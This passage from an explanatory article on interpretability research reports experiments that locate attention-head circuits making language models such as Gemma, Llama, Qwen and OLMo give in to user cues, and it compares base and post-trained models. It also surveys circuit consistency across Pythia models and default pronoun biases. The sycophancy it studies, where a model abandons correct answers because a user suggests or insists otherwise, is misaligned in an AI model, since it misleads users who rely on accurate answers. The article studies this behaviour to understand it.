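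The researchers tested the route from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2b. Replacing the outputs of three readers restored 17 of 76 answers, but only 1 when the writers' outputs were held at their cued values. Replacing the outputs of three random heads from the same layers restored 10 answers, or 3 with the writers held fixed. The writers therefore seem to pass on the effects of many heads, not just the readers.

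Outside multiple choice, the results are less consistent. The circuit heads restored 75 per cent of the answers that Gemma-2-2b gave up when a user challenged them, and 44 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. On open questions where the user stated a wrong belief, they restored only 15.6 per cent in Gemma and 7.1 per cent in Llama, and the Llama result was barely better than chance.

### What post-training changes

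Gupta and colleagues argue that the attention heads that make models give in to users already exist in pretrained models. People often blame post-training for this behavior, because human raters can prefer agreement. The researchers compared base and post-trained models on questions that both answered correctly without a cue, using both plain text and the chat format. The table shows how often each model switched to the wrong answer when a cue suggested it.

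| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, post-trained | Chat, base | Chat, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

In plain text, the base versions of Llama and Gemma follow cues more often than the post-trained versions do. In the chat format, post-training seems to teach them to follow cues, but most of the base models rarely answer correctly in that format, so there are few correct answers for a cue to change.

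The team also copied the base model's query and output weights for six circuit heads into a post-trained Tulu model. The Tulu model then followed the cue 81 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent before, so post-training hadn't put the behaviour into those weights. Post-training could still have changed what earlier layers send to the heads, and copying the post-trained model's early layers into the base model did make the base model follow cues more.

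Fine-tuning the Llama base model on just 200 ordinary assistant examples was enough to produce the behaviour in the chat format, even though none of the examples contained a cue. The fine-tuned model followed cues 86 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Eight heads found in Meta's own post-trained Llama restored 54 to 73 per cent of the switched answers, while random sets restored at most 3 per cent. This is probably the best evidence that post-training uses an existing mechanism.

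Later training can strengthen that mechanism. The researchers compared versions of the Tulu and OLMo models from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In 12 of 13 tests, the cue raised the probability of the wrong answer more after that stage than before it, and the difference was statistically significant in 11.

For one pair of models from each family, they then ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved the strength of its effect 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other version's level. Swapping some random sets of layers in Tulu had a similar effect, so the experiment failed a specificity test the researchers had set in advance. Those sets included the layer with the main writer head. In a second round, the random sets excluded the circuit's layers, and all 20 sets in each family moved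 the effect by less than 30 per cent.

The mechanism seems to work the same way for good and bad advice. Reducing Gemma-2-2b's attention to the suggestion to a tenth of its usual strength removed 75 per cent of the harm from wrong suggestions and 76 per cent of the benefit from right ones. When the user claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong, the model still chose the suggested option 71 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent without the suggestion.

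### The same algorithm in different heads

The eight heads in Llama can't be matched to heads in Gemma by number, because heads with the same number in different models need not do the same thing. To show that two models use the same mechanism, researchers have to compare what the heads do. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training.

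They searched each saved checkpoint for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. The heads that copy names on IOI appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, during or just before the models learned the task. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues saw in Pythia-1B, where step 2,000 corresponds to about 4 billion tokens. Some heads later lost their roles to others, but the overall IOI algorithm stayed the same. Larger models generally used larger circuits.

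Similar timing also appears across training runs that differ only in their random starting point. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token emerged at roughly the same checkpoints in every Pythia-14M run it examined.

The same kind of head can still have opposite effects on indirect object identification (IOI) in different models. In GPT-2 small, the heads that suppress copied words lower the correct name's score. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found a similar head that attends only to the repeated name and so helps the model. Tigges and colleagues found that such heads also help in Pythia.

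Differences between circuits are also hard to interpret, because two searches of the same model can return circuits with little in common. A large overlap, like the 78 per cent in GPT-2 Medium, is therefore more informative than a small one.

### The same asymmetry alone

The evidence on defaults mostly supports only the weakest kind of generality, which is similar behaviour. An LSTM and a transformer can both favour masculine pronouns without sharing any component, and no one has shown that they share an algorithm. Similar training text alone could explain the resemblance. Even the asymmetry doesn't always recur, since Qwen3-1.7B appears to answer by default while Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default.

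Tigges and colleagues tested pronouns and subject-verb agreement, among other tasks, but their results can't show whether the defaults recur. Their alternative prompts replaced a male name with a female one, or a plural subject with a singular one, so every prompt contained a cue. Their detailed account of a stable algorithm is also about IOI, where neither name is the default.

The Pythia models would be good for testing whether a default circuit recurs, since they come in many sizes, with saved checkpoints and, for some sizes, several random starting points. Researchers could repeat the ablation and neutral-subject tests for "his" at each checkpoint. If every model defaulted to "his" and similar components produced that default, both the preference and the circuit would be general.
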